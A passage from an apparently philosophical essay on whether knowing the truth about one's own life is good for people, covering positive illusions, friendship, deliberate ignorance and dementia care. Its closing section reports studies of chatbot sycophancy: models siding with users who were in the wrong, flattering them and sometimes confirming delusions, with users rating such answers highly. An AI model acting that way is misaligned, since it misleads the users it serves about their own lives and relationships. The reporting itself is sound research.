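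Schimmack raises a different objection, that people who overrate themselves may also overrate their happiness. On Replication Index, he describes a study he ran with Hyunji Kim, in which a student and both parents from each of 458 families rated the well-being of each family member. The tendency to rate oneself favourably on every personality trait was strongly associated with self-rated well-being, but not significantly associated with the well-being that all three raters agreed on. Either close family can't see the benefits, or the original correlation mostly reflects a habit of giving generous ratings. Hedonists may reply that family members can't see how a life feels. That is true, but then we have to rely on self-reports from people we suspect of exaggerating.

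Happier people may also come to think better of themselves. Dufner and colleagues mention several studies in which well-being predicted later increases in self-enhancement, so each probably influences the other.

Other people's reactions are mixed. In the same review, strangers judged self-enhancers slightly more favourably than other people, but acquaintances didn't. People with inflated views of their competence and assertiveness came across as more dominant and less warm. Self-enhancement can also do harm in the longer term. Bower's *Self-illusions come back to bite students* describes a study of 508 undergraduates, most of whom researchers contacted every year. Those who had expected much better grades than their school records justified reported lower self-esteem and less interest in their studies each year. Taylor responded that moderate self-enhancement can still be useful, especially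 for motivating people.

The psychologist Isabel Thielmann and colleagues recently surveyed 17 experts in several rounds to find out what they could agree on about self-knowledge. According to the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), they agreed that greater self-knowledge isn't always better for people, since awareness of one's faults can be distressing. Thielmann adds that it generally helps to know one's relative strengths and weaknesses, for instance when choosing a job. The experts also agreed that someone can know themselves well in one respect and badly in another, so findings from vocabulary tests may not hold for marriages.

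### Idealised partners

Research on couples is closer to Anna's situation. Taylor and Brown had already noted that people see their friends and relatives as better than average, and *Adaptive value of positive illusions* counts flattering beliefs about significant others as positive illusions.

In research published in 1996, Sandra Murray, John Holmes and Dale Griffin asked dating and married couples to rate themselves, their partners and their ideal partner on the same virtues and faults. People generally rated their partners more favourably than the partners rated themselves. Those who idealised their partners were happier in the relationship, and so were those whose partners idealised them. The researchers also followed dating couples for a year and found that those who idealised each other more at the start were more likely to stay together. Their satisfaction also grew more and their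 doubts faded more. People also came to see themselves more as their partners saw them.

Partners' descriptions of themselves are a weak benchmark, because a modest man's wife may be right to think he is more generous than he says he is. It is also as hard to tell a high opinion of a partner from an inflated one as it is with opinions of oneself, because people with kind partners have good reason both to think well of them and to be happy.

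Idealising a partner is also a different kind of mistake from Anna's. A woman can think her husband is funnier than he is without misunderstanding her marriage the way Anna does. Idealising can lead to Anna's kind of mistake, since a wife who is sure of her husband's honesty will find innocent explanations for his late nights. But we can't tell whether that has happened from a couple's satisfaction or from whether they stay together, because Anna is very satisfied with her marriage and will stay in it until she dies.

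Some flattering beliefs may become true. If a man grows more patient because his wife thinks he is patient, her false belief becomes true and, according to the knowledge thesis, is then good for her. However, the couples study found changes in how people saw themselves, which might mean only that both partners now shared the same illusion.

### What the benefits leave out

Taylor and Brown had to define mental health before asking whether illusions promote it. Many existing definitions included accurate self-perception, which would have counted against illusions from the start, so Taylor and Brown removed it and examined the rest: happiness, caring about others, and productive, creative work.

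Leaving out accuracy was sensible for psychologists who wanted to know the effects of illusions. But according to the knowledge thesis, accuracy about one's own life is itself part of well-being, so leaving it out is like comparing two jobs on everything except pay. The job that comes out ahead may still be the better one, but we can't be sure without knowing the pay.

Findings about the benefits of illusions can't settle whether the thesis is true, but they can help us estimate how much happiness people give up by knowing the truth. Suppose a teacher's inflated view of his teaching adds 2 points of happiness. In the earlier numerical example, a true belief about something important was worth 3 points, so if teaching is his life's work and he is badly wrong about how well he does it, he loses more than he gains. If he is a good teacher who thinks he is very good, he probably loses nothing,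 at least if Hawkins is right that small illusions are harmless. Most of the research is about small mistakes like this one.

The philosopher Allan Hazlett argues in *A Luxury of the Understanding* (2013) that some false beliefs, such as flattering ones about oneself and one's friends, are better for people than true ones would be. A defender of the knowledge thesis can accept this as a claim about the overall effects of such beliefs.

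In *Is Realism Really Bad for You?* (2008), Neera Badhwar argues that Taylor and Brown's evidence doesn't show that realistic people are worse off, and that realism and happiness go together. By realism she means a general willingness to face the facts about oneself and one's life, which a person can have while still overrating their vocabulary. A footnote in the 1988 article gives her view some support. It reports that in some studies, people with high self-esteem were the most likely to give up on an unsolvable problem when they had the chance, which suggests that confident people can recognise when they won't succeed. The undergraduates who expected unrealistic grades and grew discouraged also fit her view.

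The 2019 results are less favourable to Badhwar's view, because people with accurate views of their abilities weren't the best adjusted. But those results cover only reasoning and vocabulary. Nobody has made a similar comparison for people's beliefs about their marriages, debts or children, where mistakes can do much more harm, and Badhwar could well be right about those beliefs.

The research also complicates one attempt to explain away the feeling that truth is good in itself. Wrenn suggested that we may have come to like true beliefs because they so often accompany success. If flattering beliefs about ourselves bring more rewards than accurate ones, the same process should have made us like the flattering ones. To some extent it seems to have done so, since Taylor and Brown report that people remember their failures less well than their successes. People may sincerely say that they want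 the truth about themselves while forgetting much of it, so it is risky to infer from what they say how much they value such truths.

### Thinking well of one's friends

Some philosophers think friends *ought* to be biased in each other's favour. Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, describes Mateo, whose best friend Shelby may have cheated in her final statistics exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw her staring at her inner arm, where there is now a smudge of ink. Shelby has cheated once before and lied about it, and she did much better in this exam than in earlier ones. Mateo thinks she probably cheated, but he feels he owes it to her to believe she didn't.

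*Epistemic partialists* hold that being a good friend can involve believing better of someone than the evidence supports. As Soter explains, Sarah Stroud thinks friendship is partly a commitment to believing in our friends' goodness, and Simon Keller argues that what our friends believe about us can affect our well-being. Hazlett also thinks we can owe it to people to think about them in certain ways. Many non-philosophers seem to agree. Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo found that participants thought a close friend of someone accused of wrongdoing should be more optimistic about that person than the evidence, in the participants' own view, allowed.

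Hooker held that deep relationships require people to know each other very well, which made knowledge part of the good of friendship. Partialists think friendship sometimes also requires beliefs that are more likely to be false. If they are right, a person might have to choose between being the best possible friend and having the most accurate picture of their own life. Such a conflict wouldn't refute the knowledge thesis, because good things often conflict. A biased belief can also be true. If Shelby did study extra hard, as she says, Mateo's belief in her would be true, though partly by luck. Hawkins, who thinks lucky true beliefs are as good for us as knowledge, would say that Mateo had lost nothing.

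Opponents reply that friends need to see each other clearly to give good advice, and that we want our friends to like us as we really are. Cathy Mason surveys the arguments on both sides. In *Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously* (2024), she argues that friends should take each other seriously, and that this captures what we care about better than a demand for bias does. Another difficulty is that people can't simply decide what to believe. Mateo can look harder for evidence in Shelby's favour, or choose the kindest belief the evidence allows, but neither is sure to convince him that she is innocent.

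Soter proposes that Mateo owes Shelby *acceptance* rather than belief. A lawyer who thinks her client is guilty can still reason and act as if he were innocent. In the same way, Mateo can stop his belief from having its usual effects. He defends Shelby to other people and gives her an important role in their next group project. He also tries not to dwell on the last time she cheated or conclude that she will do it again. Soter compares this to controlling one's anger while still angry. It takes effort, and Mateo has to keep it up for as long as he thinks she did it. Soter doesn't claim to have shown that friendship ever conflicts with the evidence, only that acceptance is the best response if it does.

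On the knowledge thesis, acceptance has a clear advantage for Mateo, because he can stand by Shelby without being wrong about her if she did cheat. It may be less good for Shelby. Keller objects that people want a friend who is on their side, "not one who's good at faking it". Soter thinks acceptance avoids this objection because Mateo changes how he thinks about Shelby and not just what he says. But if he never tells her what he believes, she may think he is sure she is innocent. She would then be wrong about what her best friend thinks of her, which Hawkins counts among the important facts in a life. Mateo could prevent this by telling her that the evidence worries him and that he will stand by her anyway, though she might prefer not to hear it.

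## Is it ever better not to know?

Many people turn down the chance to learn important facts about their own lives, even when finding out would be easy. Psychologists call this *deliberate ignorance*. A defender of the knowledge thesis has to say that these people are giving up something good, but can add that they may be right to do so.

### The unread files

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 200,000 informants. At the end of 1991 the parliament of reunified Germany passed a law that let people apply to read the Stasi's files on them. Roland Jahn, who later ran the Stasi archive, learned from his file that his university had expelled him because of a tutor's report, and that the lawyer who advised him in prison was an informant. Jahn said knowing this helped him get back the life that others had stolen from him.

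Most people who suspect they have a file haven't looked. Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022), in *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, describe a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of the 973 who thought a file might exist, only 28 per cent had applied to see it. To find out why, the researchers surveyed 134 volunteers who believed they had a file and had never applied, and interviewed another 22 at length. People in the survey could choose as many of 15 reasons as they liked. These were some of the most common:

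| Reason for not reading the file | Share of the 134 |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant | 78.4% |
| A colleague may have been an informant | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative may have been an informant | 54.5% |
| It might become harder to trust people | 44.0% |
| Applying involves too much bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| The file would contain nothing new | 38.8% |
| The information may not be accurate | 29.1% |
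| Reading it might force difficult decisions | 27.6% |

The most common reason people gave for not wanting to know was that the information is irrelevant because the past can't be changed. This seems to count against the knowledge thesis, since these people apparently think the information is worth having only if they can use it. But 104 of the 105 people who gave this reason also gave others, and 73 worried that someone close to them had been an informant. One interviewee used the words "relevance" and "relevant" 21 times, yet he also said that the knowledge could "haunt you for a lifetime" and destroy friendships. Another, who suspected a former partner of betraying him, blamed the paperwork. He had filled in the forms more than once without sending them, and then explained that he didn't want to read who had betrayed him.

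These people were afraid of what their files contained, which is different from thinking the contents worthless. Their fear may have been misplaced. Hertwig and Ellerbrock noticed that many interviewees never seemed to have considered that a file might clear the people they suspected. One woman, whose relationship with her sister was already strained, believed that her sister had informed on her. If she is wrong, leaving the file unread lets her keep a false belief that hurts her.

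Some people refused to see their files for reasons other than avoiding the truth. One man thought the file was his property and wouldn't "beg" the new state to let him see it. People who think the Stasi's reports were unreliable may also not expect to learn the truth from them. The participants were volunteers, so we can't assume that others had the same reasons. None of the interviewees reported imprisonment or physical abuse, and Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that people who suffered either may be more likely to want to know who was responsible.

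### Would you want to know when you will die?

In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero asked representative samples of 1,016 Germans and 1,002 Spaniards whether they would want to know each of ten things. Five of the questions were about bad events: when they would die and from what cause, when their partner would die and from what cause, and whether a new marriage would end in divorce. Between 86 and 90 per cent of the Germans said no to each, and the Spanish answers were similar. Many people also refused pleasant information. For example, 60 per cent of the Germans didn't want to know what they were getting for Christmas. Only about 1 per cent of people in either country wanted all ten answers.

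Most of these questions were about the future, whereas the knowledge thesis is mainly about the present and the past. Someone could reasonably refuse to hear on their wedding day that they will divorce in 20 years, because knowing would spoil the years in between, and still want to know whether their partner loves them now.

In one question, about something already settled, participants imagined that they had bought a sapphire for 2,000 euros on holiday and couldn't return it. About half of the Germans said they wouldn't pay 50 euros to find out if it was genuine. They may have put no value on knowledge they couldn't use, or just thought it wasn't worth 50 euros. A sapphire is also rarely an important part of someone's life.

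Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero use *anticipated regret* to explain why people refuse to know. In their theory, people estimate how much better or worse off they would be knowing each possible answer than remaining ignorant, then base the decision on the answer that would make the biggest difference. A 50-year-old might assign −50 to learning that she will die early, 0 to learning that she will live an average span and +20 to learning that she will live to a great age. Because −50 is the furthest from zero, she chooses not to know.

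This rule ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose the woman has a 10 per cent chance of dying early and a 90 per cent chance of living to a great age. The expected value of knowing is 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 20 = 13, so on her own figures she should ask, but under the rule she shouldn't. If people do decide this way, their refusals don't show that knowing would be bad for them on balance, let alone that it has no value in itself. However, the evidence for the theory is indirect. People who avoided risk when choosing between sums of money were also more likely to refuse information, by about 4 percentage points on average, but the researchers didn't measure how people valued each answer.

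Whether a man is his child's biological father is a fact about his present life. *Uncertainty about paternity*, a separate paper by Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, reports on this question from the same interviews. Only 4 per cent of fathers in each country said they had taken a DNA test, but among men without children, 38 per cent in Germany and 33 per cent in Spain said they would take one if they became fathers. The researchers think that anticipated regret grows as the possible bad news gets closer. It may also be easier to distrust an imaginary partner than a real one, who can take offence. A quarter of Spanish mothers and 13 per cent of German mothers said they would disapprove of a test or threaten divorce.

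The knowledge thesis gives most fathers little reason to take the test anyway. If Hawkins is right that a true belief is as good for us as knowledge, then proof of fatherhood has no benefit in itself for a man who correctly believes he is the father. Only the mistaken fathers would gain a true belief. On average, the Germans guessed that 10 per cent of fathers are mistaken. Even if that guess is right, and a true belief is worth 3 points, as in earlier examples, the expected benefit to a father with no special reason for doubt is 0.3 points. The pain of a bad result and the insult to his partner could easily outweigh that.

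### Testing for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that gradually affects movement, thinking, mood and behaviour. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and a blood test can show whether they have it. According to *Huntington's disease*, a clinical primer from 2024, under 20 per cent of people at risk ask for the test, mainly because there was no treatment that could change the course of the disease. *It's being part of the big picture* (2020) puts the figure at 15 to 26 per cent.

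*Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) lists other reasons for declining the test, including fear of a bad result and worry about what it would mean for one's children. People who take the test often want to end the uncertainty and plan their lives. One person's decision to be tested can also affect a relative who has chosen not to find out. If a woman's grandfather had the disease and she tests positive, her parent on that side almost certainly carries the gene too.

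Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme for a year. The test showed a lower risk for 58 of them and a higher risk for 37, and left the risk unchanged for the other 40. They all filled in questionnaires about distress, depression and well-being before the test, about a week after the result, and again after six and twelve months.

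People who got good news were less distressed at every follow-up than before the test. Those who got bad news showed no significant change from before the test on any measure, though their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. The people whose risk hadn't changed did worst. They reported lower well-being than before the test at every follow-up, and after a year they were more depressed than either of the other groups.

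A year later, people who had learned that they would probably develop a fatal disease were doing better than people who had learned nothing definite. Uncertainty may be harder to live with than bad news, or the people who learned nothing definite may have been disappointed because they had wanted an answer. Either way, bad news did less lasting harm than one might have expected.

This may not be true of people who decline the test. Everyone in the study had asked to know and received counselling before and after the result. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* (2024) points out that studies have largely ignored people at risk who choose not to find out, perhaps because they have little contact with health services. A year is also a short time to judge the effects of knowledge that someone may live with for decades.

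### Turning down something good

None of these refusals refutes the knowledge thesis. Someone can leave a file unread and still think the truth has value, just as someone can turn down a well-paid job in a city they hate and still value money. The main reason people gave for declining the Huntington's test was the lack of a treatment. A treatment would make the result much more useful, so it makes sense that more people would then want to know. But the result could have some value even without a treatment, just not enough to outweigh the dread.

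A refusal to learn the truth counts against the thesis only if the person cared about the subject, had nothing to fear from the answer and could get it for free. Such people seem to be rare. In the survey about the Stasi files, the closest example is probably the one person out of 134 who gave irrelevance as their only reason for refusing.

The refusals may still be evidence of how much knowing is worth. If people are reasonable judges of their own interests, life knowledge can't be so valuable that it nearly always outweighs fear, awkwardness and paperwork. An objective list theorist who thought it as important as love would have to say that many of the people who never applied for their files seriously misjudged their own good. The theorist could accept this, but a more modest estimate seems more plausible.

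### Asta

In most of these cases people refuse the truth because they are afraid of it. Hawkins discusses an example from Sumner's 1996 book in which a woman named Asta wants the truth and is ruined by it. Her son has died in a war. She hopes he didn't suffer, but she wants to know either way. A soldier eventually tells her that her son suffered greatly, and describes his death in detail. The news devastates her, and the images stay with her for the rest of her life.

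Hawkins accepts that some people might want such news even if they knew what it would do to them. She also accepts that plenty of bad news makes people unhappy only for a time, and in those cases she sees no reason to deny that the knowledge was good. But she thinks knowledge that causes deep and lasting suffering can't count as good for a person, even if the person wanted it. She concludes that anyone who accepts the knowledge thesis has to limit it to exclude such cases.

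A defender could instead leave the thesis as it is and say that Asta's suffering *outweighs* the good of knowing. On Hawkins's view, the suffering *cancels* that good. Suppose the suffering lowers Asta's well-being by 40 points, and a true belief about how her son died would normally raise it by 3. Learning the truth then changes her well-being by 3 − 40 = −37 if the suffering outweighs the good, and by −40 if it cancels the good. On either view, she would have been better off not learning the truth.

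The views differ when we compare Asta with another imagined mother, Berit, whose son died in the same way. Berit never learns how he died, but an illness makes her suffer exactly as much as Asta. If suffering only outweighs the good of knowing, Asta is 3 points better off than Berit, but if it cancels that good, the two women are equally badly off. Few people will have a confident opinion about which is right. Telling Asta that the truth had been good for her in one way would sound callous, but it could still be true, and a benefit of 3 points is easy to overlook beside a loss of 40.

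Cancelling has some support in Moore's principle that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. The same true belief might add something to an ordinary life and nothing to a devastated one. But Hawkins would still have to say how much suffering makes the value of knowing disappear. If knowing is worth 3 points and that value disappears at 20 points of suffering, someone with 19 points of suffering has a total of −16 and someone with 20 has a total of −20, so one extra point of suffering lowers the total by 4. She could avoid this jump by saying the value of knowing shrinks gradually as suffering grows.

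A more serious difficulty is that suffering doesn't seem to cancel other goods that cause it. The soldier's story devastated Asta partly because she loved her son, yet hardly anyone would conclude that loving him had been no good for her. Someone who thinks knowledge is different has to explain why. Until they do, it seems better to say that Asta's suffering outweighs the good of knowing, which treats knowledge like other goods and still implies that she would have been better off not hearing the story.

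The soldier could also have told Asta only part of the truth. She is haunted by a set of images. Even Hawkins's own account of life knowledge, which requires a good deal of detail about one's life, doesn't require a mother to know what her son's wounds looked like. If the soldier had said only that her son had suffered and that it was over, she might have had most of the good of knowing with much less of the harm.

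### When hearing about it is what makes it bad for you

On the known-events thesis, the son's suffering lowers Asta's well-being only once the soldier has described it to her, and this harm is in addition to the grief the news causes. The thesis therefore gives people a reason to avoid bad news and others a reason to keep it from them.

Hawkins's first answer to this problem was that we can rarely control or predict what we learn. She adds that the awkward consequences are mainly for third parties who must decide whether to share what they know. But people with a Stasi file or a family history of Huntington's disease do have control. They can avoid one piece of news by not sending a form or not giving a blood sample, and go on learning everything else. A man who is almost sure that his former partner informed on him can also largely predict what he would read in his file. So Hawkins's first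 answer fails in the situations where people most often have to choose.

Her second answer, that learning something bad is also good for us in one way, conflicts with what she says about Asta. If knowledge that causes lasting suffering is no good at all, she can't give that answer about the worst news, which is when the known-events thesis gives people the strongest reason not to know. She could keep the answer by accepting that suffering outweighs the good of knowing but doesn't cancel it.

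### How long the pain lasts

Whether learning something painful is worth it may depend on how long a person has left to live. Suppose Dieter and Katja were both close to a man who, according to their files, reported on them for years. Learning this would lower each one's well-being by 6 units in each of the first two years. Knowing the truth about him would add 1 unit a year for the rest of their lives, starting in the first year.

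The pain takes away 12 units in total, so they break even after 12 years. Dieter is 87 and has 3 years left. If he knew, he would gain 3 units and lose 12, leaving him 9 units worse off. Katja is 55 and has 30 years left. She would gain 30 units and lose 12, leaving her 18 units better off.

But if the pain never fades, someone like Asta might lose 6 units and gain 1 for each year she lives, a net loss of 5 units a year.

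| Years left | Pain lasts two years | Pain never fades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9 | −15 |
| 12 | 0 | −60 |
| 30 | +18 | −150 |

A long life is therefore a reason to tell someone a painful truth if they will get over it, but a reason not to if they won't. The example also suggests that if someone will eventually learn a painful truth anyway, it is better to tell them early, since the pain is the same and they have the knowledge for longer. In practice, learning late may hurt more, as with donor-conceived children.

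People tend to overestimate how strongly events will affect their feelings, according to research by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert that Kauppinen describes in *What's So Great About Experience?* They expect to be miserable for a long time after a relationship ends or they lose a limb, but they are usually close to their normal mood again sooner than they expected. If Katja makes the same mistake, she will expect reading her file to be worse than it would be. If the pain lasted one year instead of two, she would break even after 6 years, though Dieter would still be 3 units worse off. There are exceptions, and Asta may be one of them.

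The example assumes that knowledge benefits a person for each year they have it. If so, learning something important an hour before death is worth almost nothing. Many people would disagree. They would want the dying man whose daughter is missing to hear that she is alive, apart from any relief it would bring him. A defender of the knowledge thesis who shares this reaction could say that understanding how one's life has gone is worth a fixed amount, however late it comes. If that amount were 15 units, Dieter and Katja would each gain 3 by reading their files. The knowledge thesis is compatible with both views, and the choice between them matters a great deal for old people.

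### Finding out the hard way

Kauppinen mainly discusses a different way of learning an unpleasant truth. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what having a child will be like for them until they have one. If so, people can't decide whether to have a child by comparing how life would feel with and without one. Paul suggests they could decide by asking whether they want to find out. Kauppinen accepts that finding out would be good for them but thinks it is worth far too little to justify having a child.

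He illustrates this with figures. Learning what it is like to be a parent is worth 10 units, and never learning what a childless life would have been like is worth −5, so a parent gains 5 units overall. Someone who stays childless gains 5 units but loses 10, for an overall loss of 5. But life as a parent could otherwise be worth anything from −100 to 100 units, and life without children anything from 20 to 60, so someone who hates being a parent could lose far more than they gain by finding that out. The difference in knowledge adds only 10 units in favour of having a child, so it should decide the matter only if the two lives are otherwise within 10 units of each other.

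This is a strong objection to having a child out of curiosity, but a weaker one to asking about something that has already happened. Asta's son was dead before the soldier spoke, so by asking she risked the pain of knowing but not the death itself. Likewise, someone who opens a Stasi file doesn't cause a friend to have been an informant. On the known-events thesis, however, the two kinds of choice are more alike, because a betrayal can make your life worse only once you learn of it.

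Kauppinen's sense of proportion still seems right for both. If nothing useful can come of an answer and it carries a serious risk of making someone miserable for years, the value of knowing is unlikely to be a good enough reason to ask. It could well be a good enough reason when the likely pain is mild or short.

### Comforting lies in dementia care

Carers of people with dementia often have to decide whether to tell them painful truths, and may face the same decision several times a day. A mother with dementia might forget that one of her daughters died at age nine, and ask every afternoon when the girl will be home from school. Her carer could tell her that her daughter is dead, say that school hasn't finished yet, or ask her what her daughter is like.

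Professional advice has varied. Reality orientation, which many hospitals adopted from the 1960s onwards, involves reminding people of the date, where they are and what is happening around them. The social worker Naomi Feil developed an alternative called validation, in which carers respond to the feelings behind what someone says and don't correct the facts. Others go further and defend outright lies when the truth would cause pointless distress.

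The knowledge thesis gives very little support to telling this mother the truth. In the example of Dieter and Katja, the pain came once and the knowledge lasted, but she would forget the truth and grieve again each time she heard it. If she were told once a day and grieved for an hour each time, she would grieve 365 times in a year and gain no lasting knowledge. Even if knowing something briefly were as good as knowing it for years, there would be no reason to tell her more than once.

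But if her husband dies now, telling her may allow her to go to the funeral and grieve with her family, even if she has forgotten his death a month later. Her family can tell her when he dies without having to repeat it every time she asks where he is.

The case for lying to her is weaker than the case against telling her that her daughter is dead. She already believes that her daughter is alive, and a carer who says that school hasn't finished adds to that mistake. On the view that false beliefs are bad in themselves, this leaves her slightly worse off. The lie may also upset her later, when it gets dark and her daughter still hasn't come home. Asking her about her daughter avoids both problems, and she may enjoy talking about what she still remembers.

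Lies are riskier in the early stages of dementia. A man who remembers more than his carers expect may notice that they have given him three different explanations for his wife's absence, and stop trusting anything they tell him. Carers can also come to rely on lies that mostly benefit themselves. Telling a man that his wife is on her way may spare him an hour of anguish, but carers may also say it just to get him to take his tablets quickly.

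A person with a new diagnosis could ask relatives in advance never to lie to them, or could release those relatives from any duty to mention a death again. But an earlier wish can conflict with what is good for the person now. Suppose the mother had always hated being lied to and had asked her family to tell her the truth whatever happened. On Parfit's Success Theory, which counts past desires, that request still matters to how well her life goes, even though she has forgotten making it. Her distress each time she hears that her daughter is dead matters too. If she mainly wanted not to be deceived, her family can respect most of that wish by saying nothing false, without telling her about the death every afternoon.

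## Are users worse off when an AI system spares them unwelcome truths?

Carers sometimes comfort people with things that aren't true, and machines can do the same. Around 2000, some engineers proposed robot pets as company for lonely older people, and philosophers asked whether the comfort would depend on a mistaken belief. That question now applies much more widely, because people ask chatbots about their quarrels, health and work, and often get the answer they were hoping for.

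### Robot dogs

Sony's robot dog AIBO could wag its tail, answer to its name and express six "emotions", and its promoters described it as a companion with real feelings. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) argues that people can get most of the benefits of a living pet from such a robot only if they mistake it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal, so owners who benefit much from it must delude themselves. Sparrow thinks that this delusion breaches a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, and that designing robots that encourage it is unethical.

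Someone can breach a moral duty to themselves without making anybody worse off. Sparrow even allows that deluded owners benefit. To conclude that they also lose something, we would have to add a claim like the knowledge thesis.

The philosopher Russell Blackford replied in 2012 that sentimentality about a robot dog is much like other small indulgences people allow themselves every day, and that someone committed to the truth can still allow a few. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, goes further and denies that attachment to robot pets involves sentimentality. People cry over characters in novels without believing that the characters exist, and someone might enjoy a robot dog in the same way.

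There is also some evidence that machines can please people without deluding them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that flattery from a computer improves people's mood even when they recognise that it is insincere or inaccurate. A few minutes of flattery is very different from years of living with a robot, but the finding makes it less obvious that the comfort a robot gives has to rest on a false belief.

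Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, raise another objection, which doesn't depend on delusion. They expect that care homes under financial pressure would use robots to replace staff, so residents would see fewer people. Even a robot vacuum could deprive an isolated resident of a daily chat with the cleaner. A hedonist can accept this objection, because lonely people are usually unhappy. Sparrow and Sparrow also think it is unethical to replace real social contact with an imitation, and they propose asking older people, in an organised discussion, whether they want such robots.

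### Advice that takes the user's side

Unlike the robot dog AIBO, a chatbot can tell people something false about their own marriage. Researchers use the word *sycophancy* for AI systems' tendency to agree with users or flatter them too readily. Du and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary error because a flattering answer can mislead people without containing a false statement, by exaggerating what is good and leaving out what is bad.

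In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed things that users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to the paper's 2025 version, so the rates may not hold for the models people use now.

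The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The second experiment also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got the flattering AI with those who got the critical one.

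| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, author varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| How far they felt in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the live chats, these effects were about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated the quality of the flattering AI's answers 9 per cent higher and said they were more likely to use it again. It made no difference whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply. Many described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", and people described the critical one that way about as often.

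It is harder to say how many of these people ended up with a false belief. Readers had judged the posters in the imagined disputes, but nobody judged who was right in the real disputes, which the researchers had chosen for their ambiguity. Some participants who felt more in the right after a flattering chat may well have been right.

In the live chats, the comparison AI had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from a harsh AI making people feel guiltier than they should. The experiments show that a chatbot can change how people see their part in a quarrel and what they intend to do about it, but not that the flattered participants always had the less accurate view.

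### Three weeks of being agreed with

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison. Their neutral AI presented several points of view, and a second step removed any validating language from its answers. In the longest of their five studies, they divided 1,364 Americans among a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one and no AI. Those with an AI talked to it 12 times in three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that agreeing with it could do some harm.

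People with the flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with others, so the flattering AI had not replaced human company in the way Sparrow and Sparrow feared robots would. The difference in satisfaction seems to come from how people compared the chatbot with other people. Those with the neutral AI felt noticeably better understood by other people than by the chatbot (a gap of 0.56 points), but for those with the flattering AI the gap was only 0.13 points.

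The flattering AI did no other measurable harm. It made no measurable difference to how good or bad people felt over the three weeks, and it didn't lead them to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. In an additional study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the flattering AI were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than those who talked to the neutral one, and no less able to take that person's perspective. This is some reason to suspect that the harsh AI Cheng and colleagues used for comparison enlarged the effects they found, although the two teams measured different things.

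Another 500 participants talked briefly with all three kinds of AI, without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

All of these experiments used versions of one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with instructions to behave in a particular way. The results are best read as evidence about a style of answering, which newer models may show more or less strongly.

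### False beliefs that users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 to find out how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. To protect privacy, other Claude models graded each conversation, from none to severe, for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At the severe level, the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information.

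Severe cases were rare, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues think this second figure is probably too low, since people who come to believe something false don't always mention it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

The figures are approximate. When the researchers checked the grades against human ratings, more than 95 per cent were within one level, but that isn't a strict standard on a four-level scale. A chatbot may also be unreliable at recognising when another version of itself is flattering someone.

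The distortions were mostly about the users' own lives. They most often concerned what somebody else was thinking or feeling, such as whether an ex-partner secretly still cared. The chatbot also misled users about their own identity and abilities. It mostly agreed with things the user already believed, and seldom made things up. The user then built on the answer and came back for more.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort reality got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But when people had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it (one said of a message, "it wasn't me"), their ratings were well below average.

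People can complain only about harms they notice. A user who sends a bad message usually finds out when the reply arrives, whereas a user with a false belief thinks they have learned something. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and some had already ended relationships or lost money because of them. The ratings are limited because they apply to whole conversations, and we don't know how the same people would have rated a more honest answer.

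This matters because companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a program that Anthropic uses to predict these preferences and had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers with this program did not much change how often they were misleading or overbearing.

### A weak novel

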